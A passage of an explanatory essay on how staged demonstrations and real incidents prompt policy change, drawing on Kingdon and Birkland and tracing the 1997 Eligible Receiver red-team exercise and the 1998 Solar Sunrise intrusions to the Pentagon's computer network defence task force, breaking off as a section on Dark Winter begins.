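# Staged demonstrations and real incidents as triggers of policy change

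## How demonstrations and incidents can change policy

A staged demonstration is an exercise, test, experiment or disclosure that someone arranges to show that a danger is real before it causes harm. An incident is an unplanned or hostile event, whether or not it does much damage. Governments have changed laws, budgets and organisations after both. Sometimes a demonstration and an incident came within months of each other, which makes it hard to tell which one prompted officials to act. The distinction matters to anyone who wants protection in place before people are harmed, because they can arrange a demonstration but cannot ethically arrange an incident.

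Staged demonstrations and real incidents form a continuum. Tabletop exercises are at one end. In these, officials talk through their decisions in a role-played crisis without touching real systems, as in Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. A red team has authority to attack its own side's systems as an enemy would. Its live attacks are planned, but the systems and the defenders' mistakes are real, as in the Pentagon's 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver. In a laboratory experiment, researchers control the conditions but don't know the result in advance. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It counts as an incident because nobody planned it, though people can argue for years about how close it came to causing harm. Events that do cause serious harm are at the other end. A test can also become an incident if it escapes its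 limits.

Two more terms come from the debate over artificial intelligence. A capability disclosure is a developer's report to government or the public that its AI model can do something dangerous. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a much larger future danger credible, although writers on AI disagree about which events qualify.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The standard account of how events lead to policy comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention, and the policy stream contains the proposals specialists have worked out. The politics stream consists of party control, interest groups' preferences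 and the national mood as politicians perceive it. When attention, a workable proposal and political will coincide, a policy window opens briefly. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people or groups who keep a proposal ready, must push it while the window is open. Most windows close unused. Officials usually turn to other problems before anyone could develop a proposal from scratch, so one generally has to exist before the event. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

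Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for something that suddenly draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem. He used it loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' own experiences. His examples included the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of the rising cost of medicine that people had already vaguely sensed.

*After Disaster*, political scientist Thomas Birkland's 1997 comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines focusing events strictly enough to measure them. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody knows how much an event will focus attention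 until they have seen what follows. He looked for effects in the two years after each event.

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposed dropping symbols and personal experience from the definition of a focusing event. Under this narrower definition, a focusing event is outside the control of the main actors, who cannot plan it for their own advantage as they could a protest rally. That excludes every staged demonstration. Kingdon's looser definition can include demonstrations, since a red team's success can become a symbol, and sitting through a simulated epidemic gives an official a kind of personal experience. But only officials learn of a secret exercise, so it lacks the public pressure that follows a disaster.

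Birkland argues that even real disasters do not create new policies by themselves, though they can break a deadlock or speed up a trend. He once thought that an event clarifies what went wrong, but he later rejected that view as too mechanical. After school shootings, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and small school budgets. Congress then passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, both of which were within its power to legislate. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got weapons past airport checkpoints and entered cockpits through doors that did not lock. Legislation addressed both weaknesses, but the debate also covered bomb detectors, checks on airport staff and many other measures that specialists had wanted for years.

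Events that come close together reinforce each other. Kingdon's transport interviewees mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the next year. A demonstration might similarly strengthen the effect of a later incident on policy. It might also deprive officials of an excuse. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that officials who can call a disaster unforeseeable shift the blame from human failing to chance. That is harder to do if a red team showed them the same weakness a year earlier.

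### Policy made before any disaster

People rarely describe American policymaking as proactive, as Rob DeLeo, a political scientist at Bentley University, remarked in *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems* (2010). DeLeo specialises in the exceptions. In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, he separates ordinary problems, which are already hurting people, from "anticipatory problems", where the harm lies in the future but people are concerned now because they foresee a possible catastrophe. His cases are nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming.

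When there is no disaster to point to, advocates rely on what political scientists call indicators, such as temperatures, case counts and other statistics. In theory, these numbers should lead to better-informed decisions, but DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, holds that information matters only some of the time.

Figures in *During Disaster* suggest that congressional attention to a disease only loosely follows the number of people it infects. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of debates in Congress, for each quarter from 1995 to 2020 and compared them with the number of cases worldwide. About 685 additional cases of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2002 and 2003, were associated with roughly 16% more mentions. For avian influenza, about eight additional human cases were associated with roughly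 a third more. Avian flu never infected more than 120 people in a year during the outbreak that began in 2003. Presumably Congress worried that it might become a pandemic, and a handful of cases was enough to make that seem possible.

So a future danger can get attention before it kills anyone, at least when the early signs are concrete, but funding is harder to get. Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, quotes DeLeo's complaint that the country asks officials to stave off threats while legislators don't give them the funds to prepare. A staged demonstration is meant to close this gap by making a future problem feel more like a present one.

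### Levels of policy change

"It changed policy" can mean that a senator gave a speech or that every airline in the world rebuilt its cockpit doors. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates getting an idea onto the agenda from its formal adoption, and adoption in turn from implementation. For comparing demonstrations with incidents a slightly finer scale is useful:

1. Attention, meaning hearings, news coverage and speeches. School shootings reliably produce this and often little more.
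2. Internal reorganisation, where a body changes its own offices, duties or procedures. The US House of Representatives did this in May 2020 when it voted to allow remote hearings during the COVID-19 pandemic.
3. Money. In March 2020 an $8.3 billion package for the pandemic response became law two days after its introduction.
4. Binding rules, such as the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its cargo on the Alaskan coast.
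5. Rules that people carry out. Inspectors inspect, firms comply, and the equipment works.

The order is roughly one of difficulty, and cases do not always climb it step by step. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, was a reorganisation that took an act of Congress. A new law can also amount to less than it seems. Congress enacted eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020, and DeLeo and colleagues found that they paid for relief, testing and care or loosened the terms of existing programmes. None of them tried to change institutions so as to prevent the next pandemic. (Congress was, to be fair, in the middle of this one.)

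### Which event deserves the credit

"Credit" is a better word than "attribution" for identifying what caused a policy change, because investigators use "attribution" to mean finding out who or what carried out an attack. People tend to credit whichever event was most dramatic. Four checks help to correct for this: the order of events, what the documents cite, whether the proposal already existed, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

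The easiest way to test whether an event caused a policy change is to check which came first, but this can only rule causes out. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks reported in 2004, so its findings cannot explain the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks, or the Department of Homeland Security, which was created in 2002.

Citations in laws, orders and testimony are better evidence, but people cite events for effect. Birkland found that, after the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups named particular spills when they appeared before congressional committees, while oil industry representatives talked about spills in general and avoided linking them to the Exxon Valdez. A citation may therefore show only that a speaker found an event useful. The absence of a citation also proves little if an exercise was secret.

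The most revealing fact about a policy change is often whether the proposal existed before the incident. The American right had wanted many, perhaps most, of the Patriot Act's provisions for years. The September 11 attacks account for the Act's timing, since those provisions probably would not have passed without them, but they account for much less of its content. Similarly, Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spill legislation when the Exxon Valdez spill broke the deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act.

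The last check, whether the change would have happened without the event, is the hardest. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland cites, found that the closed circle of officials and legislators who promoted nuclear power in the United States had collapsed by 1974, and that the civilian nuclear option was by then practically dead. That was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many people believe the accident ended the American nuclear industry, and plans for new plants had dwindled by the early 1980s. The decline would probably have continued without the accident, though the accident may have sped it up.

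It is always somewhat uncertain whether an event caused a policy change, because nobody can rerun history without the event. Comparisons reduce that uncertainty. Countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power from the 2011 Fukushima accident, so the accident alone cannot explain what any one of them did. If officials rejected a proposal in the spring and adopted it in the autumn, an event that summer is a good candidate for the cause.

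### Why officials discount staged evidence

The organisers of a demonstration choose the scenario, the target, the rules and when to stop, and they usually want a particular result. A sceptical official can fairly ask whether the demonstration would have produced the same alarming outcome even if the real danger were slight.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much this doubt should count. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that outsiders could cripple a certain network. Evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

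Suppose a red team breaks into the network. If the danger is real, the team had an 80% chance of succeeding. But the rules were generous, so it would have had a 40% chance even against a network that no real outsider could cripple. The ratio is 80 to 40, or 2, so the official's odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and belief in the danger rises from 10% to 2/11, about 18%. Stricter rules might cut the chance of a false alarm from 40% to 10%. If the 80% chance stayed the same, the ratio would be 8, the odds would become 8:9, and belief would rise to 8/17, about 47%. The break-in may look identical in both cases, but it is stronger evidence under the stricter rules because a false alarm is less likely.

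The same arithmetic applies to the extreme case, a tabletop exercise in which the epidemic's spread is scripted. The exercise provides no evidence about whether a real epidemic would spread, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a belief of 10% stays at 10%. It can still be strong evidence about whether officials know who has the power to close an airport, because their answers aren't scripted.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence from a demonstration. Suppose the organisers run the strict test ten times, independently, and announce only that a break-in occurred. At least one attempt will succeed about 65% of the time if the danger is not real, and almost certainly if it is. The ratio therefore drops from 8 to about 1.5, and belief rises only to about 15%, less than after a single test under generous rules. By contrast, three independent demonstrations with a ratio of 2 each provide as much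 evidence as one with a ratio of 8, though demonstrations designed by the same people are seldom independent.

Some design choices therefore make a demonstration harder to dismiss. Defenders who get no notice show their everyday alertness, including whether they spot the attack at all. Beating forewarned defenders is in one respect more impressive, but they have often agreed on limits with the attackers. Live systems matter because a mock-up may lack the protections of the real thing or contain a flaw planted for the demonstration. Attackers who use ordinary tools show what an ordinary enemy could do, whereas a success with secret tools or inside knowledge is weak evidence of what anyone without them could do. Independent judges can define success in advance and publish the failures too, which deals with the problem of the ten tests.

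Demonstrations that provide evidence nearly as strong as a real incident also risk causing one. An attack on a live system, for example, can do real damage, so responsible organisers stop early, and critics can then say that the decisive step never took place.

People can discount real incidents too. Three Mile Island did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, and industry representatives told Congress it was a success for the reactor's layers of backup protection. Policy change also depends on more than what officials believe. An official whose estimate of the risk has risen from 10% to 47% may still have no proposal ready and no votes to pass one. A disaster brings victims and pictures, which change the politics as well as the estimate.

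## Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise, 1997 to 1999

American intelligence agencies began testing the security of computers by trying to break into them in the late 1960s. Their "tiger teams", forerunners of the modern red team, attacked some of the best-designed systems of the day and got in every time. Policy followed slowly. In 1978 computer scientists proposed a scheme for rating how secure a computer was. In 1987 a federal committee told agencies that by 1992 they must handle national security information only on operating systems with at least a modest rating. An incident got a quicker response. On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program known as the Internet worm disrupted the Internet, which was then mainly a research network that the Defense Department sponsored. A federally funded emergency response team opened at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh the following January, and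 some military units and the nuclear weapons laboratories soon formed their own. (It is, of course, much easier to set up a response team than to design a secure computer.)

By the mid-1990s the armed forces did much of their routine business on networks that they shared with the public. Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* describes a 1995 tabletop exercise at the RAND Corporation, whose organisers concluded that countries with far weaker armed forces could use computer attacks to hit American pipelines and power grids. In July 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on threats to such "critical infrastructure". It became known as the Marsh Commission, after its chairman, the retired general Robert Marsh. Specialists and the White House were already working on the problem by 1997, but many officers still regarded computer security as a job for support staff.

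### The exercise of June 1997

Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan of the Air Force had struggled in two earlier posts to get his colleagues to take computer security seriously. In February 1996 he became director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. He now had expert hackers on his staff, and he proposed that they attack the Pentagon's networks during Eligible Receiver. Eligible Receiver was a series of no-notice exercises in which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, tested how the armed forces plan and act in a crisis.

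The 1997 Eligible Receiver exercise ran from 9 to 13 June, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of unclassified briefing slides from 1999. The exercise was the first large one about an attack on information networks. The participants included five of the military's major commands, the CIA, the FBI, and the State, Justice and Transportation departments.

In the scenario, North Korea, Iran and Cuba were trying to force the United States to change its policies towards them. The first phase was an entirely simulated attack on civilian power and telephone systems. The map in the slides marks nine places, from Norfolk in Virginia to the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The imaginary attackers entered the power systems through the software that operators use to control equipment remotely, and they overloaded telephone networks to disrupt the 911 emergency service.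 The planners based this on an assessment of real weaknesses, using public sources. Within the scenario, the attacks were meant to make the public demand action.

In the second phase, a red team of about 25 people from the NSA actually broke into working Defense Department computers. Their main targets were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Defense Logistics Agency, and the commands responsible for the Pacific, space, transport and special operations. They altered and removed data, interrupted e-mail, disrupted telephones and made some services unavailable. All of their attacks used publicly available hacking tools. Some intrusions relied on passwords that staff had given out over the telephone or left in the rubbish, and others used well-known flaws that nobody had fixed.

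John Campbell, a brigadier general who led the Joint Staff division that dealt with the results, described the preparations at the Atlantic Council's public discussion *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012). For about six months before the exercise, the red team explored the department's networks and left a harmless "marker file" wherever it got in, as proof. The rules barred the team from using inside information, so that it would resemble an ordinary enemy. During the exercise, officials watched a professionally made evening news programme about each day's imaginary events.

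The planners had set aside two weeks for the exercise, with another two in reserve, but it ended after four days because the red team had done so well. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said afterwards that it had done only about 30% of what it could have.

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) uses newly released documents to describe a third, physical phase of the exercise, which the best-known earlier history had missed. Participants playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship, the MV National Pride, with Iranian accomplices. Other imaginary attackers struck satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii and took four civilians hostage. Officials had to work out whether a dozen or more attacks on power systems, a hijacking and a hostage crisis were part of one campaign. Slides the Joint Chiefs of Staff used during the game include the assessment that North Korea and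 Iran were probably cooperating and that a much larger computer attack might follow. It isn't clear how much the real intrusions hampered the response to the imaginary violence.

The blackouts were scripted, so they were not evidence that hackers could cause a real one. The intrusions are much harder to dismiss, because the defenders had no notice, the systems were live and the tools were ordinary. A sceptic could object that few enemies had 25 NSA specialists and six months to prepare. Campbell also recalled that Pacific Command was one of the few commands that wanted to take part, so the targets were not a random sample, although the commands that volunteered were probably not the worst defended.

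The 1999 slides list eight observations from the exercise:

- Military and civilian networks depended heavily on each other.
- National decision-making was too slow for attacks of this speed.
- Nobody had a structure or process for coordinating the department's defence, or for working with the rest of the government, allies and companies.
- The system for warning of an attack was inadequate.
- The department had little ability to detect or assess attacks.
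- It was very difficult to tell what kind of attack was under way and who was responsible.
- Many legal questions remained open.
- Poor security habits had made the attacks easier.

Several of the problems concerned people rather than machines. Intrusion detection software, for instance, worked well, but reports of what it detected arrived two weeks late. The legal problem was that the police deal with crimes while the armed forces deal with attacks on the country, and an intrusion does not show which of the two it is. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps, who took part, wrote that it was hard to judge where a series of crimes became a concerted attack. He also worried that a military response might seem to break the rules against using the armed forces for police work.

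### What had changed by January 1998

News of the exercise spread quickly inside the government. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily censored set of slides from the summer of 1997, sets out the follow-up plan. Technical teams visited the victims from 23 June, ten days after the exercise ended. The heads of the major commands received a briefing on 25 June, the Marsh Commission on 26 June and the armed services on 2 July. The Defense Secretary's briefing was due on 3 July. By then the NSA had given 80% of its list of weaknesses to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, and expected to finish the rest by 1 August.

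The plan was vaguer about organisation than about technical repairs. The Joint Staff was still asking which capabilities and organisational changes it needed. For the national level, the slides list little beyond "continued refinement" of policy, support for the commission, and an expanded interagency group, which is followed by a question mark.

The Marsh Commission, which reported in October 1997, had begun work in 1996, before Eligible Receiver, but the exercise gave it a fresh example. According to Martelle, the exercise also sped up plans for INFOCON, a computer alert level that was a counterpart to DEFCON, the scale of war readiness for American forces. Colonel Walter Rhoads, who commanded an early Air Force computer warfare squadron, said in the Atlantic Council discussion that his unit had first used INFOCON in an earlier exercise, in February 1996.

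Nobody had settled who should lead the defence. A few weeks after the exercise, Campbell's division briefed General Peter Pace, the Joint Staff's director of operations. The recommendations were addressed to organisations all over the department, and it became obvious that no single one could carry them out. Pace ended the meeting early and told the briefers to find out who should be in charge. In November 1997 the services' operations deputies were still discussing whether to enlarge a small response cell on the Joint Staff or give the job to an existing command or an agency such as DISA or the NSA. The services did not want any outside agency telling them how to run their networks, and Campbell recalled that putting a support agency in charge was out of the question.

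The department did start one new body in January 1998, the Defense-Wide Information Assurance Program, to oversee computer security across the organisation. It grew out of a separate task force's concern that networks were multiplying faster than anyone could manage them. Officials approved between 30 and 34 posts for the program, but by 2001 it had never filled more than 16, and it could not make the services supply staff.

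After seven months, officials had repaired some systems, briefed nearly everyone who mattered and held many meetings. On the scale of policy change, this counts as attention and a little internal reorganisation.

### Solar Sunrise

On 3 February 1998, Air Force monitors noticed an intruder in a computer at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington. Investigators later dated the first break-ins to 1 February. They named the case Solar Sunrise after Solaris, the operating system on the affected machines. Solaris had a well-known flaw that let an outsider take complete control of a computer, and a patch for it already existed.

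The intruder used nearly the same method each time. He checked whether a machine had the flaw, used it to get in, installed a program that collected data, including many passwords, and came back later for the results. He targeted domain name servers, the computers that translate machine names into network addresses. The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified records, reports that by late February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised Defense Department systems. The intrusions and attempts reached bases from Maryland to Okinawa and were also traced through universities such as Harvard.

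The timing of the intrusions made them alarming. Iraq had refused to let United Nations weapons inspectors into certain sites, and by 6 February the United States was sending some 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Investigators then found that some of the intrusions had passed through Emirnet, an Internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. The computers were unclassified, but the armed forces used systems like them to arrange transport, supplies, pay and medical care. Someone who corrupted the records on such systems could have slowed the deployment.

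According to the 1999 slides, officials considered a coordinated strategic attack the worst case, terrorists or criminals possible, and ordinary hackers most likely. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a similar account a few weeks after the intrusions. He said officials were convinced after about the first week that the intruders were "probably hackers", but could not be sure because part of the trail led overseas (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). Officials therefore did fear an Iraqi attack, but that fear seems to have weakened well before the case ended.

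Officials acted before they had traced the intruders. The Pentagon set up a crisis team and a 24-hour watch, sent emergency teams to the worst-affected sites, repaired vulnerable machines and installed detection systems at important points in the network. Pacific Command told its staff not to trust a connection just because it came from another government computer. Tracing the intruders took longer because they had hopped through many machines, and investigators needed a court order or the owner's consent to examine each one. Harvard handed over its records on 13 February. The owner of another machine the intruders had used agreed to keep fuller logs for the Air Force.

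On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in Cloverdale, California. On 18 March Israeli police arrested their mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum, a teenager who called himself the Analyzer. One of the boys said they did it for the power. They had not entered any classified system or damaged any data, and their tools were only moderately sophisticated.

### Who is in charge?

At a Pentagon meeting of about 30 people, Hamre asked who was in charge, and nobody answered. Campbell then either raised his hand or jumped because somebody poked him (in 2012 he could not remember which), and he got the job.

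People who tell this story disagree about when the meeting happened, which affects how much credit each event deserves. Jason Healey and Karl Grindal, in an article for the Atlantic Council, put it during Solar Sunrise. Campbell told the story as part of his account of the exercise. James Bryan, then a newly promoted Army general, was also in the room, and his memories would put the meeting in early 1998, which fits the later date. He left for Pacific Command about a month after the meeting and had been there about a year when Admiral Dennis Blair took over in early 1999.

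The form of the organisation was still undecided after a leader was found. The National Security Archive (2019), using documents donated by Healey and Grindal, describes the two options that remained by May 1998. One was to expand a centre for electronic and information warfare in San Antonio, Texas. The other was to create a joint task force inside DISA's headquarters near Washington. The services' operations deputies recommended San Antonio. DISA's director then offered the use of his agency's network operations centre, which already had the monitoring equipment, and the Joint Chiefs chose DISA.

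Most of the later dates in the table come from two US Air Force documents. One is a short set of slides, *JTF Computer Network Defense*. The other is a staff paper dated 14 October, *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force (CND-JTF)*, which Healey (1998) wrote as a captain working on the plans.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 June 1997 | Eligible Receiver |
| 25 June–3 July 1997 | Briefings for military commanders, the Marsh Commission, the services and the Defense Secretary |
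| October 1997 | The Marsh Commission reports |
| November 1997 | The services' operations deputies discuss who should lead the defence |
| January 1998 | The Defense-Wide Information Assurance Program begins |
| 1–26 February 1998 | Solar Sunrise |
| February 1998 | The Justice Department and FBI set up the National Infrastructure Protection Center |
| May 1998 | President Clinton issues Presidential Decision Directive 63; the operations deputies recommend San Antonio for the task force |
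| 23 July 1998 | DISA becomes the task force's host |
| August 1998 | The Joint Chiefs decide to create a strong task force |
| 4 December 1998 | The Defense Secretary signs the charter of the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense |
| By 31 December 1998 | The task force begins work |

Arguments about the details took up the autumn of 1998. The Navy objected that Air Force officers would hold the top two posts. Regional commanders saw orders about their networks as meddling. Legal and investigative staff wanted their own people on the task force, while the Joint Staff wanted to keep it small. The task force began with 23 authorised posts, in addition to Campbell as commander. According to Route Fifty's *Cybervillains come under fire* (1999), its first-year budget was $5.2 million, funded by DISA and the services. When Bryan took command in 2000, he found about 30 people in a car park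 and asked whether they were the whole task force.

Unlike the January programme, the task force could, at least on paper, direct the defence of the whole department's networks during an attack. But its remit did not cover all the problems the exercise had found. DISA and the Joint Staff's communications directorate wanted it to run red teams, assess weaknesses and check security before an attack. Healey wrote that the services had "strongly resisted" this, and the task force was not given these duties.

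That was a serious gap, because both the red team and the teenagers had used flaws that administrators already knew about. In 1999 Air Force investigators examined the previous year's intrusions in which someone had gained full control of a machine, and judged only 13% definitely unpreventable. DISA did create a process that required administrators to acknowledge security alerts and report what they had done about them. But in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department still did not consistently fix the weaknesses its red teams discovered.

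### Credit for the task force

In 2012 Campbell called Eligible Receiver "the whole reason" his task force existed, and said that it had scared the hell out of a lot of people. He had already said in August 1999 that the unit grew out of the exercise, as Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) reported. Martelle likewise writes that the exercise led directly to what became US Cyber Command.

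Other accounts give the incident more weight. According to the National Security Archive's 2019 account, the difficulty of responding to Solar Sunrise confirmed the exercise's findings and "drove home the need" for a new body. Healey's October 1998 paper cites both events, Solar Sunrise first, as examples of a lack of central control, and adds that the department had long recognised the need for someone to be in charge. That paper is the best of these sources because Healey wrote it before the task force opened, for colleagues who had been in the same meetings. The accounts are not independent, though, because Healey also chaired the 2012 discussion, co-wrote the Atlantic Council article and helped supply the Archive with its documents.

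The 1999 slides compare the two events. Under the heading "Confirmed ELIGIBLE RECEIVER findings", they list five problems: unresolved legal issues, the lack of effective warning, insufficient intrusion detection, organisational weaknesses that slowed the response, and the difficulty of identifying attackers. All five had been among the exercise's findings. If the slides are right, the real intrusions revealed almost no problems that the red team hadn't already shown officials.

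Most of the new entries in the Solar Sunrise summary are about what to do next, including the need for a standing response team. Another new entry describes the intrusions as a "high interest, high visibility issue" that increased the pressure for a quick response. The planners of Eligible Receiver had written public pressure into the exercise's script, and eight months later the intrusions by two boys in California created some real public pressure.

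The list of confirmed findings omits the one about power stations and the telephone system. The exercise only simulated attacks on these, and the teenagers did not attack them, so Solar Sunrise provided no evidence about that half of the exercise. The slides therefore support a narrower claim than their heading. The incident confirmed only what the red team had shown by actually breaking in and what officials had shown by failing to coordinate.

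Solar Sunrise probably broke a deadlock over a task force that had been proposed because of the exercise. By Campbell's account, staff had started planning the task force before February 1998. But in the seven and a half months between the exercise and the intrusions, officials had not agreed on who should lead it. The Joint Chiefs decided about six months after Solar Sunrise, and the charter followed in December.

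Nobody can rule out that the Pentagon would have set up the task force by the end of 1998 anyway, since planning had begun and big organisations are slow. The January 1998 programme is some evidence against this. It dealt with a related problem and had the support of the department's chief information officer, but still could not get the services to fill half its posts. Campbell thought that the task force would also have failed without protection from Hamre and Blair, who was then director of the Joint Staff. Hamre had just spent three weeks managing a crisis in which he could not find out who the attacker was.

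It is equally doubtful that Solar Sunrise would have been enough without the exercise, because worse intrusions had not been enough before. Between April 1990 and May 1991, Dutch teenagers entered at least 34 Defense Department computers. As American forces prepared for war with Iraq, the hackers offered to use their access to a military logistics system on Saddam Hussein's behalf for $1 million. Iraq did not take up the offer, but if it had, the hackers could have disrupted supplies to the troops. This wartime near miss did not lead to a joint command, partly because the department depended much less on networks in 1991. But in 1998 the department also had a recent list of findings, a group of officers who had spent months discussing remedies, and a general who could take responsibility.

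The Army provides a small natural comparison because it had not taken part in Eligible Receiver. It showed little urgency until Solar Sunrise revealed that it had no effective way to monitor its own networks for intruders. In response, the Army ordered its signals command to develop intrusion detection systems.

Officials had feared an Iraqi attack and found two schoolboys, but this minor incident had so much influence because most of them took it as evidence that the danger was serious. If teenagers with moderately sophisticated tools could collect the Pentagon's passwords for weeks, a hostile government could presumably do far worse. The slides end with the question of what "determined and sophisticated attackers" might achieve. The mistake about Iraq also showed that the United States might go into a war without knowing whether its enemy had already attacked.

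Hamre used the episode to promote plans for encryption and electronic identification across the department. In mid-March he toured five European countries to warn NATO allies that the same thing could happen to them. He called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. That may have been true of the pattern of break-ins, but it overstated how organised the attackers were.

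Neither event did much to bring about the civilian measures of 1998. The National Infrastructure Protection Center was an FBI-based office that brought together investigators and analysts from several agencies to warn of attacks and investigate them. Michael Vatis, its first director, told the National Security Archive that the Justice Department and FBI set it up in February "right as SOLAR SUNRISE was happening". Its planners must have started work earlier, so the incident did not prompt the center's creation, though it was the center's first test. Vatis believed the investigation ended quickly because one office coordinated it.

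Presidential Decision Directive 63 formally authorised the center that May. It set a national goal of protecting critical infrastructure from physical and computer attack, called for a partnership between government and industry, and required a yearly progress report. The Archive traces the directive to the lessons of the exercise and the intrusions, but Clinton had appointed a commission to recommend such a policy before either event, and it had reported seven months before the directive. The two events probably made the commission's recommendations easier to accept.

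### From the task force to Cyber Command

Eligible Receiver's admirers often trace Cyber Command back to it, and the link is real, though it runs through several reorganisations. The task force moved under US Space Command in 1999. It later took on attack as well as defence and was renamed, a change that accounts date anywhere from the end of 1999 to April 2001. Strategic Command took it over in 2002. In 2004 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld split it into a defensive half, which worked alongside DISA, and an offensive half at the NSA.

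In October 2008 the NSA discovered the first known breach of the military's classified networks. It devised a remedy within a day, which strengthened its case for running both halves. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the two halves to merge as US Cyber Command in June 2009. The new command began work in 2010 and became a full combatant command, on a level with Strategic Command, in May 2018, almost 21 years after the exercise. The exercise can be credited with the first step, but the later ones had other causes, including the 2008 breach.

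### Moonlight Maze

While officials were designing the task force, investigators were following a much more serious set of intrusions, which they called Moonlight Maze. The intruders took large amounts of sensitive but unclassified information from the Defense Department, other federal agencies, universities and companies, and American investigators came to suspect Russia. Warner dates the discovery to 1998, when Defense Department administrators spotted the pattern, but parts of it had been visible earlier. The National Security Archive's collection of Moonlight Maze records begins with a Navy incident report of 10 October 1996 and includes three reports of intrusions or attempts from April and May 1997, just before Eligible Receiver.

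Foreign spies may therefore have been inside the Pentagon's networks while the NSA was demonstrating that they could get in. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, based on interviews with two former senior NSA officials, includes the claim that the exercise uncovered such spies. Nothing in the declassified slides supports this, though the censors removed a good deal.

Moonlight Maze was worse than Solar Sunrise in almost every respect. It lasted for years, and the intruders knew what they wanted and took it. Yet its effect on policy is much harder to find, and no new organisation or directive can be traced to it as clearly as the task force can be traced to Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise. Warner says that it heightened concerns that the Pentagon's advisers and congressional auditors had already raised in 1996. In 1999 Vatis told Congress about intruders who had taken sensitive government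 information, and urged legislators to see the threat as a present one.

The difference makes sense given what makes an event focus attention. Solar Sunrise was sudden, it coincided with a military crisis, and it ended with arrests that Hamre could talk about on a tour of Europe. Moonlight Maze emerged gradually from scattered reports. The FBI classified many of its memos as secret, and there was no arrest to announce. Much of the reorganisation Moonlight Maze might have prompted was already under way by the time investigators understood its scale.

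However, secrecy makes it easy to underestimate the effect of Moonlight Maze. The investigation was already producing a steady stream of records when the Joint Chiefs made their decision in August 1998, and some of the chiefs may have had it in mind. Healey's paper from that October and the slides from 1999 mention only Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise, but the paper and slides were unclassified and could hardly have included a secret investigation that was still open.

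## Dark Winter and the anthrax letters, 2000 to 2004

In May 2000, federal, state and local officials took part in TOPOFF (short for "top officials"), an exercise that Congress had ordered to test the country's response to terrorism. The biological part was an imaginary outbreak of plague in Denver. California Healthline's *Experts Question Health System's Readiness for Potential Bioterrorism* gives the toll as 4,000 infected and 2,000 dead, with hospitals closed and no drugs left.

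A small group of doctors had been trying for some years to interest the government in the threat of biological attacks. The best known was D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox. *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (Henderson, 1998) singled out smallpox and anthrax as the agents of special concern. Henderson also founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University. He later told Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh medical magazine, that the major federal meetings on preparedness in the 1990s had been full of police, fire and arms control people and had included no physicians.

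Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the virus, so an outbreak would almost certainly be deliberate. Most people would have little protection, because the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972. In 2000 the Clinton administration ordered 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine, with the first deliveries due in 2004. Democracy Now! asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) why it wanted the vaccine at that time, for a September 2000 radio programme called *Bio Terrorism a Phantom Menace*. The agency replied that the directive had come down as a national priority. The programme also reported that many arms control officials and scientists thought the chance of a biological attack was close to zero.

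### Two days at Andrews Air Force Base

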